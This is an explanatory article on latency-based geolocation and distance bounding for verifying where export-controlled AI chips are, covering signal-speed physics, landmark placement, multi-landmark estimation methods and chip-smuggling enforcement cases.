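# Latency-based geolocation and distance bounding for verifying the location of AI chips

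## What a latency-based location check is and why AI chips would need one

A latency-based location check uses a network to find the maximum distance a computer chip could be from a server. The server, at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. Researchers have proposed such checks for the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China and some other countries, but smugglers still take them there.

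Suppose the chip is in a data centre in Tokyo and the server is in Osaka. The server is the landmark, a trusted machine at a known location that sends messages and times the replies. It is used by the verifier, the party that checks a location claim, which could be a government agency or the company that designed the chip. The chip is the prover, the device whose location is in question. The landmark generates a long random number, called the challenge, starts its clock and sends the number to Tokyo. The chip computes a signature on the challenge, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the signature arrives in Osaka, the landmark stops its clock and records the round-trip time (RTT). If the signature is valid, the landmark converts the RTT into a distance bound, the farthest the prover could be from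 the landmark given that time and an assumed top signal speed.

Because the challenge is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance and send it early. The signature ties the answer to one chip, provided the owner cannot copy the key out of that chip. The landmark relies only on its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

The Japanese example comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A message takes 4.665 milliseconds to go one way between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka, so the round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. A circle of that size reaches North Korea but not China. If the Japanese buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the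 one-way time would rise to 24.24 milliseconds and the distance bound to 4,848 km. The circle would then take in most of China, and the verifier could no longer rule China out. This would not prove smuggling, since congestion or an indirect cable route could delay a reply from a chip still in Japan just as much, and IAPS treats such a result as grounds for further investigation. Both times are averages from ordinary network measurements, and the time a real chip needs to compute its signature would widen both circles a little.

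The check works only if the chip responds. It lets owners support a claim about where their chips are, but if a chip never answers, the verifier learns only that it did not respond. A reply contains no information about the work the chip is doing.

### The enforcement problem

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, loses track of them as they pass through a chain of server makers, cloud companies and data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Smugglers usually send the chips through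 third countries. In a case described in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, prosecutors allege that a Californian dealer gave manufacturers false papers about the final destination and sent more than $300 million worth of servers to Malaysia and Singapore, and that the servers then went on to China. Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives an estimate by the Center for New American Security, a think tank, of about 100,000 processors in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced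 Semiconductors*, 2026).

A licence lets the agency examine a buyer before the chips ship. Afterwards it has to rely on paperwork and visits, and both have failed. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment describes $2.5 billion of orders through a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million worth of servers diverted to China. The accused allegedly showed auditors dummy servers in Super Micro's own boxes and labels, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. One of the men has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia also had trouble inspecting Megaspeed, a Singapore company to which it stopped selling in June 2025. Huang testified that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let the inspectors open certain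 boxes, but also that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). These problems have led to interest in remote checks, which an empty casing could not pass because it cannot sign a challenge. A bill called the Chip Security Act would make remote checks compulsory, and Nvidia says it has begun to address them with its own software.

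### Three questions about location

Discussions of location checks tend to run together three questions that call for quite different evidence.

A single distance bound can show that a chip is outside every forbidden country. If the landmark is farther from the nearest forbidden territory than the distance bound, the chip must be on permitted ground, and the verifier doesn't need to know which town it is in. The margin is wide in most of the world. IAPS estimates that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need several landmarks, that parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one per major city or subregion, and that several dozen would cover the whole world. Places close to a border are harder. Gdansk in Poland is roughly 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a bound of 933 km from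 a landmark in either city could not rule out forbidden territory.

To check whether a chip is at its registered site, the verifier needs a registry that lists each chip's identity, buyer and declared location. A landmark close to the declared site can confirm that the chip is in the area, but timing over the internet is unlikely to identify the building, since even a bound of 50 km would cover every data centre in a large city. The registry would still let the verifier notice a move between two permitted places, such as from a declared site in Kuala Lumpur to Singapore, about 300 km away. Such a move could be an early warning of smuggling, because smuggled chips often pass through permitted countries first.

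If the verifier knows nothing beforehand about where a chip is, it has to estimate the chip's position by combining delays to several landmarks. Authorities would need such an estimate to find stolen chips or a large group of processors that nobody has reported. The estimate is statistical and, unlike a distance bound, can be wrong in either direction. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at anywhere from 10 to 1,000 km. The best recent algorithms get the median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed, but most of the academic work behind such figures gives little consideration to owners who try to hide. An error of more than several kilometres makes the estimate impractical for detecting clusters of chips.

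Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country is the easiest of these tasks, largely because delaying replies doesn't help a cheating owner pass. The owner can always delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route. Selective delays can shift a position estimate towards a false location, but they only widen a distance bound, which makes it harder to show that the chip is outside the country. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that if the measurements cannot rule out a restricted country, the regulator can assume that the chip is there. To pass falsely, a chip in a forbidden country would have to answer faster than the verifier thought possible over that distance, and the speed of light limits how fast it can answer. An honest owner needs only one fast, valid reply to show that the chip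 is outside the country, however many slow ones came before it.

Still, a chip's country reveals little about who uses it. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would all pass a location check. The November 2026 rule addresses this practice separately by requiring licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other countries.

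### Why satellite, Wi-Fi and address lookups are weaker

Timing is much less precise than the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver find its own location to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But the receiver calculates that location by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so a verifier relying on its report has to trust the radio signals that reached an antenna on the owner's premises. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites two demonstrations: one research team built the equipment for about $200, and in 2013 researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed no sign of trouble. Signing the report would not help, because a signature shows which chip sent the coordinates, not whether they are true. Satellite signals are also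 faint or absent where AI chips operate, indoors among metal racks and radio interference.

Wi-Fi or cell-tower lookup compares the transmitters a device reports detecting with a map of known ones, which in cities locates the device to within 50 to 500 metres. But the owner of a data centre controls which transmitters are near the chip, and most such schemes would need an antenna on the chip itself. Looking up the chip's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, needs only a database that matches addresses to places. But the database locates the connection, not the chip, so an owner can hide the chip's location by sending its traffic through a proxy, a machine that relays traffic so that it seems to come from the proxy's own address. O'Gara and colleagues would keep these network records as supporting evidence, because a message's route may contradict a claimed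 location even though it cannot establish one.

In each of these methods, the owner can replace the signals or records used as evidence with false ones at modest cost, and no physical law prevents this. Owners can also influence delays, but they cannot make them shorter than the time light takes to make the journey.

Some satellite signals are harder to forge than civilian GPS. The United States reserves its encrypted GPS signals for the military, but the European Union's Galileo system offers civilians Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which adds a cryptographic check to the data its satellites broadcast. A receiver can then reject data that did not originate with Galileo. Replay is still a problem, because a receiver calculates its position from when each signal arrives, and a genuine signal that someone records and plays back later still contains authentic data. O'Gara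 and colleagues give this as a reason the chip might need a secure clock nearby. They add that owners would probably have to install antennas and that the scheme's operator would have to pay for access to satellite services. They think such services could supplement internet timing near sensitive borders, where accuracy matters most, but they leave open whether the security and cost would be acceptable.

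### Three classes of opponent

How secure a location check needs to be depends on who holds the chip. IAPS uses three classes of opponent from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The classes differ in how much the opponent will spend on cheating and how much it minds being caught.

Minimally adversarial opponents, such as an American technology company under domestic regulation, spend little and are very anxious not to get caught. GPS or a rough timing check against public servers is probably good enough for them, because the threat of punishment is the main deterrent.

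Covertly adversarial opponents will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. IAPS has in mind international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments. If the charges are true, the Super Micro defendants forged documents and staged equipment, which would put them in this class and make it the one that matters most for smuggling. IAPS expects that even an imperfect timing check would probably deter such opponents, because they would have to keep a false location consistent at every check. Little testing supports that judgement. Most published schemes were designed for a minimally adversarial opponent, a cloud provider that moves customers' data abroad to save money, and they usually assume that it has no private high-speed link.

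Openly adversarial opponents, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are detected. IAPS concludes that only provably secure hardware or software would stop them. It expects current timing checks to make a smuggled cluster more expensive for a state to run and to catch the state's occasional mistakes.

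## From round-trip time to a maximum distance

The distance bound follows from three things: the RTT, the top signal speed and the time the chip needs to answer. Call the straight-line distance between the landmark and the chip *d*, and the top speed *v*. The challenge takes at least *d*/*v* to reach the chip, and the signature takes at least *d*/*v* to come back. In between comes the processing delay, the time the chip spends computing the signature. Let *p* be the shortest this could possibly be. The RTT then cannot be less than 2*d*/*v* + *p*, and rearranging gives the bound:

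*d* ≤ *v* × (RTT − *p*) / 2

If the RTT is 10 milliseconds (ms), the top speed is 200 km per ms and *p* is 1 ms, the chip is at most 900 km away. A verifier who is unsure about *p* can set it to zero, which raises the bound to 1,000 km. A bound that is too long is safer than one that is too short, because it can only lead the verifier to reject an honest chip, not to accept a chip in a forbidden country. The bound can be too short if the verifier subtracts more processing time than the chip used, or assumes a top speed that some signal can exceed.

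Half the RTT gives a valid maximum distance even when the two directions take different times, as they often do, since data may leave over one cable and return over another. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot point out in *Location Verification on the Internet* (2014) that half the RTT is only the average of the two one-way delays. They wanted to check whether a device was inside a triangle of three servers, where the difference mattered, so they devised a way to approximate the shorter delay. For a distance bound, the average is good enough because it is never less than the shorter delay. If the challenge takes 4 ms and the reply takes 6 ms, the average is 5 ms, which gives a bound of 1,000 km at 200 km per millisecond. The shorter leg shows that the chip is within 800 km, so using the average only loosens the bound. Timing each leg directly would require trusting the chip's clock.

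### Light in vacuum and light in glass

Light covers 299,792 km per second in a vacuum, or about 300 km per millisecond. A round trip crosses the distance twice, so each millisecond of RTT allows for up to 150 km between the landmark and the chip.

Light travels more slowly in glass than in a vacuum. A material's refractive index is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in that material. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the index of standard optical fibre as about 1.468 at the infrared wavelength of 1,550 nanometres. Dividing the speed of light in a vacuum, 299,792 km per second, by 1.468 gives about 204,000 km per second, the figure in *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), so 1 ms of round trip corresponds to about 102 km of cable. Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, use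 the same speed. Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, round it to two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, as does IAPS, so each millisecond of RTT corresponds to about 100 km. This rounding errs in the unsafe direction because it makes the bound about 2% too short. The error is 20 km on a bound of 1,000 km, which rarely matters, though it nearly does in the Tokyo example below.

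One-way times are easy to confuse with round-trip times. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says a signal takes about 20 ms to cross the United States at two-thirds of the speed of light. A signal at that speed travels 4,000 km in 20 ms, so his figure is for one direction, and a landmark would record a round trip of about 40 ms. A verifier who confused the two would calculate a maximum distance that is half or double the correct one.

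### Where the rest of the time goes

Real round trips take much longer than the straight-line minimum. Much of the excess comes from path stretch, the length of the cable route divided by the straight-line distance. Cables go around mountains and along coasts, and network companies hand traffic to one another only where they have agreed to connect. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a server in New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm and Munich, then back to Stockholm and on to Helsinki before it crossed the Atlantic. It travelled 11,050 km between points 7,500 km apart, a path stretch of about 1.5.

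Some routes are much slower than their distance suggests. IAPS reports an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 ms gives a bound of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this bound doesn't rule out any location.

The stretch also depends on who carries the traffic. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) used a map of long-distance American cables to work out the shortest route between each pair of endpoints. Companies with few cables had much longer detours than the two with the widest coverage. Even a large company may not send traffic the fastest way. *Aspen* (2026) timed messages between Google's twelve North American cloud regions, and for 12 of the 66 pairs, going through a third region was faster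 than taking the direct link. For one pair, the indirect route cut the RTT from 41.7 ms to 29.0 ms, which would tighten a distance bound from 4,170 km to 2,900 km at 100 km per millisecond of RTT.

Routers add more delay. Each one reads a packet's destination and passes the packet on, but if the outgoing line is busy, the packet waits in a queue. The last mile, which is the connection between a customer and the nearest large network, can also be slow for a home but is usually fast for a data centre. IAPS recommends putting the landmarks in data centres too, with as few routers as possible between them and the main fibre lines. The last part of the delay is processing time, which depends on the chip's hardware and software.

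All these delays only loosen the bound, so the verifier can safely ignore them. Correcting for them is riskier. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) subtracted the delay to the first router from the total to remove the last mile on the measuring side. This is reasonable for ordinary servers, but the delay to the first router varies. If it was longer when measured separately than during the timed exchange, the subtraction would remove too much and make the bound too short.

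### Why the shortest reply counts

A landmark can send many challenges and keep only the shortest RTT. Each valid reply gives a true upper limit on the distance, so the smallest of these limits is also true. The fastest reply spent the least time in queues, whereas an average would include the queuing delays of the slower replies.

The differences between readings are large enough to matter. Ye and colleagues ran 42 servers in 29 countries and waited for connections from scanners, which are computers that try to connect to huge numbers of internet addresses. They timed each scanner's reply as it connected, then immediately sent it other messages and timed the replies to those. Across 990,204 pairs of readings, the median difference was 2.8 ms, equivalent to 280 km at fibre speed. In about a quarter of the pairs, it was more than 10 ms, or 1,000 km. Some of this may come from networks treating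 the two kinds of message differently, but one reading is still not enough.

Researchers who check locations at scale all use the shortest round-trip time they measure. Marques and Gasser take the shortest reading of the day for each pair of machines. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) sent three messages to each target from 20 measuring devices and used the shortest of up to 60 replies. Spreading the readings over time also helps. In the ten minutes that *Aspen* measured, six of Google's links changed route, and their round-trip times jumped from one level to another. A verifier who measured only on the slower route would get a looser bound than the faster route would give. However, repeating the measurement cannot remove the delay from a detour that every message takes.

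Taking the minimum round-trip time does not correct an error in the landmark's recorded position. If the landmark is 50 km from where the verifier thinks it is, the circle drawn around it is also misplaced by 50 km. RIPE Atlas is a public network of more than 14,000 measuring devices. Many of their positions are reported by the people who host them, and some are wrong. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) describes a way to find these errors by looking for replies that would have had to travel faster than light does in fibre. A verifier would presumably know the positions of its own landmarks more accurately, but Ye and colleagues, who rented their servers from cloud companies, still allowed a margin of 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about each server's position.

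With those margins, the study tested the locations that two commercial databases gave for 113,655 addresses and found 6,852 (6%) to be physically impossible. It excluded addresses with an RTT above 100 ms, because that RTT only places an address within a radius of 10,000 km, which covers about half the planet. The test could refute a location with a single server, even when the scanner's true position remained unknown. A verifier would use the same reasoning to rule out a forbidden country, though the scanners had no particular reason to evade the test.

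### How fast the internet is in practice

A common way to compare routes is by effective speed, which is twice the straight-line distance divided by the RTT. In 2006, Katz-Bassett and colleagues proposed a ceiling of four-ninths of the speed of light, or about 133 km per millisecond. Ye and colleagues report that the ceiling held for all but 0.04% of the paths in that work. The ceiling became known as the "Speed of the Internet", although Abdou and colleagues warn that the actual speed varies with the time of day, the region and the network. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* still uses the ceiling, and treats a server's supposed location as an error if the reply would have had to travel faster.

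It is no longer safe as a security bound. *D-GATE* (2023) describes a test in which a machine in a Paris data centre timed replies from cloud data centres in Madrid and Northern Virginia. The table lists these results alongside the two averages from the IAPS example. The distances from Osaka are calculated between city centres.

| Route | Straight-line distance | RTT | Effective speed | Share of light speed |
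|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Northern Virginia | 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 165 km/ms | 55% |
| Paris to Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 114 km/ms | 38% |
| Osaka to Tokyo | about 400 km | 9.33 ms | 85 km/ms | 28% |
| Osaka to Shanghai | about 1,360 km | 48.48 ms | 56 km/ms | 19% |

The Virginia server replied faster than the old limit of four-ninths of the speed of light allows. A verifier in Paris who assumed that limit would have concluded that the server was at most 5,100 km away, which is too short by more than 1,200 km. At 200 km per millisecond the bound is 7,660 km, which is correct. The cable route can't have been much longer than a straight line, since 76.6 ms is enough for only about 7,800 km of fibre in each direction. The four-ninths figure describes how most of the internet behaved in 2006, and an owner with a better connection than most can exceed it.

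Typical routes are much slower than the Atlantic one. *Dissecting Latency* cites an estimate that the median internet path takes 3.1 times as long as light would need in a vacuum. Light takes about 1.5 times as long to travel through glass as through a vacuum, so the median path takes 2.1 times as long as light would need in a perfectly straight fibre.

### Choosing the top speed

The verifier can defensibly set *v* to either the speed of light in ordinary fibre or the speed of light in a vacuum. The fibre speed gives a maximum distance about a third shorter, but it limits only signals travelling through ordinary glass, and signals travel faster through at least three other media.

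Hollow-core fibre guides light through a channel of gas or empty space instead of solid glass. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives it a refractive index of about 1.003, so light travels through it at 299 km per millisecond, nearly its speed in a vacuum. Over a 40 km link, a round trip takes 124 microseconds less than in ordinary glass fibre, and financial traders have paid for that saving since 2021 or 2022. Over 1,000 km, the saving would be about 3.1 ms, and a verifier who assumed ordinary glass would place the chip about 310 km too close.

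Microwave links send radio signals through the air from tower to tower, also at almost the speed of light. *cISP* (2018) proposed an internet provider built on these links, because fibre's slower speed and winding routes make internet delays three to four times longer than light would take. Towers can follow a straighter line than buried cable, so microwave reduces both causes of delay. Wide stretches of sea are hard to cross because each tower has to be in sight of the next.

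Satellites can pass signals to one another by laser through the vacuum of space, but current consumer services are slow. *StarRTT* (2026) measured Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, in Japan and found an average RTT of about 35 ms when one satellite linked the user to a ground station, and over 40 ms when the signal seemed to pass between satellites. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (2025) reports a median RTT of 62 ms from an aircraft whose median distance from Tokyo was 2,450 km. Light can travel that distance and back in 16.3 ms. For 138 of Beverly and colleagues' targets, the measuring devices included Starlink devices, but none of these recorded the shortest RTT.

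A private satellite link could conceivably be faster than fibre, but the signal loses time travelling to and from orbit. The in-flight study calculated that the trips up to the satellite and down take about 6.6 ms of each round trip. Given that delay, and ignoring the horizontal distance the signal covers on its way up and down, a laser route would be faster than a perfectly straight fibre only beyond roughly 2,000 km. Most real fibre is far from straight, so the laser could be faster at shorter distances too. IAPS adds that switching a signal between fibre and radio or laser at each end also takes time. It suggests using fibre speed for now and moving to vacuum speed if faster links prove to be a serious concern.

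No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a verifier can safely use that speed to calculate a chip's maximum distance. However, this overestimates how far away honest chips could be, because their replies travel more slowly through optical fibre and take indirect routes. IAPS tried this method with a moderate number of real delay measurements and thought that honest chips would fail verification quite often, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This estimate is tentative, IAPS does not publish the measurements behind it, and the failure rate would depend heavily on where the landmarks were.

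Suppose a landmark is a distance *L* from an honest chip and a distance *B* from the nearest forbidden territory. If the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip whose reply takes 3.1 times the minimum, the median ratio, appears to be up to 3.1*L* away. It passes only if 3.1*L* is less than *B*, so the landmark must be less than a third as far from the chip as from the border. If the verifier assumes fibre speed instead, the factor falls to 2.1. Half of all paths are slower than the median, so a verifier who wanted most honest chips to pass would need landmarks even closer to them.

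IAPS suggests that calibrating the landmarks might reduce the failures, for example by having them measure the usual delays between one another. But if the verifier subtracts a usual delay that a faster link would avoid, physics no longer guarantees the bound.

Over very long distances, the choice of speed hardly matters. Beverly and colleagues divided the world into five regions and tested whether blocks of internet addresses were in use in the region that had registered them. When they raised the assumed speed from two-thirds of the speed of light to the full speed, the share of blocks that fitted their registration rose by only about 0.1%. The choice matters much more for ruling out a particular country a thousand kilometres away.

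### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai again

In the IAPS example, the one-way times to Osaka were 4.665 ms from Tokyo and 24.24 ms from Shanghai. The table gives the maximum distance for each time under different assumptions about the top signal speed, with processing delay set to zero.

| Assumed top speed | Speed | Bound from 4.665 ms one way | Bound from 24.24 ms one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-ninths of light speed | 133 km/ms | 622 km | 3,230 km |
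| Fibre, rounded to two-thirds | 200 km/ms | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Fibre, index 1.468 | 204 km/ms | 952 km | 4,945 km |
| Hollow-core fibre | 299 km/ms | 1,394 km | 7,245 km |
| Vacuum | 300 km/ms | 1,399 km | 7,267 km |

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip's round-trip time of 9.33 ms rules out Shanghai by more than 400 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle's radius is about 1,400 km, so it includes Shanghai. To make the round trip in 9.33 ms, a signal would have to travel in a straight line across the sea at an average of 292 km per millisecond, which is over 97% of the speed of light. Even a perfectly straight ordinary fibre would need more than 13 ms.

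The part of China nearest to Osaka is in Jilin province, not Shanghai. A narrow strip of Jilin runs between Russia and North Korea and almost reaches the Sea of Japan. Its tip is about 957 km from central Osaka, and Hunchun, the nearest Chinese city, is about 1,010 km away. The IAPS bound of 933 km therefore excludes China by only 24 km. With the more exact fibre speed, the margin falls to about 5 km, which is less than the width of Osaka. Ye and colleagues allowed at least 50 km for the position of their servers, and the same allowance here would eliminate the margin. A hidden data centre at the tip of Jilin is improbable, and a direct cable from there to Osaka is even more so. But a verifier who relies on that is making a judgement about infrastructure, which is weaker than a physical bound.

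The readings are averages, so the shortest of many replies would give a tighter bound. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, excluding Shanghai requires an RTT below 9.1 ms, only about a quarter of a millisecond less than the average. Excluding all of China requires an RTT below about 6.4 ms. This is physically possible, since straight fibre between Tokyo and Osaka would allow a round trip of about 4 ms, but the chip would need an unusually direct route.

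For the chip in Shanghai, the choice of speed makes no difference because neither circle excludes China. At vacuum speed, the bound is more than five times the true distance.

A closer landmark would help the honest owner far more than a lower assumed speed. IAPS left Tokyo without a landmark for the sake of the example. The nearest point in China, the tip of Jilin, is about 1,080 km from Tokyo, so a landmark in Tokyo could accept replies within 7.2 ms and still exclude all of China, even assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. In the D-GATE test, two neighbouring data centres in Paris exchanged messages in 0.668 ms. If a Tokyo chip's network were as fast, the chip would have about 6.5 ms left for computing its signature and for any delays.

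## Estimating a position from many landmark servers, and how added delay distorts it

The round-trip time to a landmark in Tokyo can show that a chip is outside China, but not which direction it is from Tokyo. A chip 300 km north of the landmark could produce the same time as one 300 km south. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks the verifier can narrow its location to the area where all the circles overlap. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that a machine within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark must be somewhere around Belgium.

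If the verifier draws the circles using the speed of light in fibre, their overlap is often as large as a big country, because most replies travel far more slowly than that. For a more precise estimate, researchers replace this physical limit with speeds measured on the internet. This makes the circles small enough for the estimate to be useful, but the chip is no longer physically guaranteed to be inside them.

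### Constraint-based geolocation

Gueye and colleagues published constraint-based geolocation (CBG) in 2004, and later researchers have mostly modified it or compared their own methods with it. Gill, Ganjali and colleagues describe the steps in *Dude, where's that IP?*. First, each landmark calibrates by pinging all the others, which means sending a short message and timing the automatic reply. The landmarks' positions are known, so each pair gives one distance and one delay. The landmarks repeat the measurement and keep a value close to the fastest (the 2.5th percentile), which removes most of the delay caused by congestion.

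Each landmark then plots its delays against the distances and draws the straight line closest to the points without passing above any of them. This "best line" represents the fastest travel the landmark has seen at any distance. When the landmark pings the target, it uses the line to convert the delay into a distance, which becomes the radius of a circle. The method estimates the target's position as the centre of the area where all the circles overlap.

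The best line usually corresponds to a speed much lower than that of light in fibre. For one landmark that Weinberg and colleagues plotted, the speed is 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the fibre speed of 200 km per millisecond, so the calibrated circle has less than half the radius of the physical one.

Take three imaginary landmarks on a flat map. B is 1,050 km east of A, and C is 800 km north of A, which puts B and C about 1,320 km apart. The round trip takes 21 ms between A and B, 20 ms between A and C, and 26.4 ms between B and C. In each landmark's fastest measurement, the signal covered 100 km per millisecond in each direction, so all three adopt that speed (real best lines can also include a fixed delay). The chip is 300 km east and 400 km north of A, and the landmarks measure these times:

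| Landmark | True distance to the chip | RTT | Radius at fibre speed | Calibrated radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 km | 11 ms | 1,100 km | 550 km |
| B | 850 km | 18 ms | 1,800 km | 900 km |
| C | 500 km | 11 ms | 1,100 km | 550 km |

The calibrated circles overlap in an area of about 14,000 km², roughly the size of Montenegro, and its centre is about 25 km from the chip. Circles drawn assuming fibre speed overlap in about 1.9 million km², nearly the size of Mexico.

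The extra precision depends on the chip's connection being no faster than those between the landmarks. Suppose the chip had an unusually direct link to B, on which signals covered 150 km per millisecond. The RTT would fall to 11.3 ms and B's calibrated radius to 567 km, although the chip is 850 km away. The circles around B and C would no longer touch, and the method would find no position. Congestion near a landmark during calibration can cause the same error, because it makes the best line too slow and the circles too small.

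Gill and colleagues report that CBG's original tests gave a mean error of 78 km in Europe and 182 km in the United States. The overlap covered about 10,000 km² in Europe and 100,000 km² in North America.

### Rings and probabilities

CBG uses only the fastest calibration points, while later methods also try to use the slower ones. Octant, published in 2007, estimates a minimum distance as well as a maximum, because a target that replies slowly is probably not nearby. Each landmark therefore places the target within a ring instead of a disc. Octant also replaces the straight line with a curve around the outer edge of the calibration points, gives less weight to long delays, and locates the routers along the path to account for detours. Octant reported a median error of 35 to 40 km, with little improvement beyond 15 landmarks.

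Spotter (2011) pools the calibration data from all the landmarks and calculates the average distance for each delay, along with the spread around that average. Each landmark then contributes a ring of probability, highest at the average distance and falling off on both sides. Spotter combines the rings into a map of where the target is most likely to be. *CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, cites Spotter as having a median error as low as a few kilometres.

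These refinements did badly when Weinberg and colleagues tried them worldwide. They recruited 40 volunteers and 150 paid participants who reported where their computers were, then estimated each computer's location from its delays to landmark servers. CBG's overlap contained the true location for 90% of the computers, while Octant's missed it for about half. Half of Spotter's predictions were more than 10,000 km from the true location.

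The centres of the predicted areas were about equally far from the computer's true location for every method. CBG did better because its areas were large enough to include the computer anyway. The researchers think queues and detours caused most of the delay in the slower calibration points, so the methods that relied on those points underestimated how fast a signal could travel. Long queues also make it unreliable to infer a minimum distance from a delay, because a nearby machine on a busy network can reply as slowly as a distant one. Several earlier papers had found that simple models worked better in China, and congestion is one proposed explanation.

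The comparison put Octant and Spotter at a disadvantage. Weinberg and colleagues wrote their own versions from incomplete published descriptions and had to omit Octant's route tracing. Most participants used a web browser on Windows, which added delays that affect CBG less because it ignores slow readings. A chip that signs its replies promptly would give less noisy timings, but a verifier still can't assume that an unfamiliar data centre has a connection like the ones in the calibration data.

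To fix CBG's remaining misses, the same researchers developed CBG++, which draws both a calibrated circle and a fibre-speed circle around every landmark. It finds the area where the most fibre-speed circles overlap and discards any calibrated circle that doesn't reach it. It then looks for the largest group of remaining calibrated circles that all overlap in one area. CBG++ also never lets the speed given by a best line fall below 84.5 km per millisecond. With these changes, every predicted area contained the true location, although the researchers checked this on the same computers that had exposed the problem.

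### Which landmarks help

Most landmarks don't narrow the estimate. When Weinberg and colleagues timed each test computer from all 250 of the fixed, well-documented machines in the RIPE Atlas network, a large majority of the circles were so big that removing them left the overlap unchanged. Nearby landmarks were more often useful, but the distant landmarks that were useful reduced the area as much on average as the close ones, because a large circle can still exclude part of the area if its landmark is in the right direction. The researchers therefore timed each target first from three landmarks per continent, to identify its continent, and then from 25 more chosen at random on that continent.

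A target is hardest to locate when its landmarks are all far away on the same side. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) found this in a simulation of European servers. When the method put a server in Spain in the wrong country, the landmarks were bunched in one direction 95% of the time, compared with 20% for servers in Romania, which has neighbours on every side. A verifier would face the same problem near the Chinese border, since it presumably couldn't keep trusted landmarks on the Chinese side.

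In the same simulation, adding landmarks improved accuracy markedly between 10 and 80 per server and only slowly after that. On a real network, using 80 instead of 40 changed the median error by less than half a kilometre. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, found larger gains in the United States. They could place about 20% of honest machines within 100 km of their claimed locations with 22 landmarks, about 25% with 37, and about 45% with 450. They attribute the improvement to the greater variety of internet providers among the landmarks, which makes it more likely that at least one landmark has a direct route to the target.

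### Testing where proxies really are

Of the tests described here on machines whose operators had a reason to misstate their locations, the largest examined commercial proxies. Companies sell access to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through a server in a country the customer chooses. Weinberg was using a VPN to study internet censorship when a server advertised as being in Saudi Arabia failed to block gambling websites. The server was in a data centre in Germany, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where he was a doctoral student.

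Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 proxy servers from seven companies, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. About 90% of the proxies did not respond to pings, so the researchers had to send messages through them to the landmarks from a computer in Frankfurt. The measured time therefore included the trip from Frankfurt to the proxy and the trip from the proxy to the landmark. To remove the Frankfurt-to-proxy time, they had their computer contact itself through each proxy, which covers that trip twice, and subtracted about half of the result.

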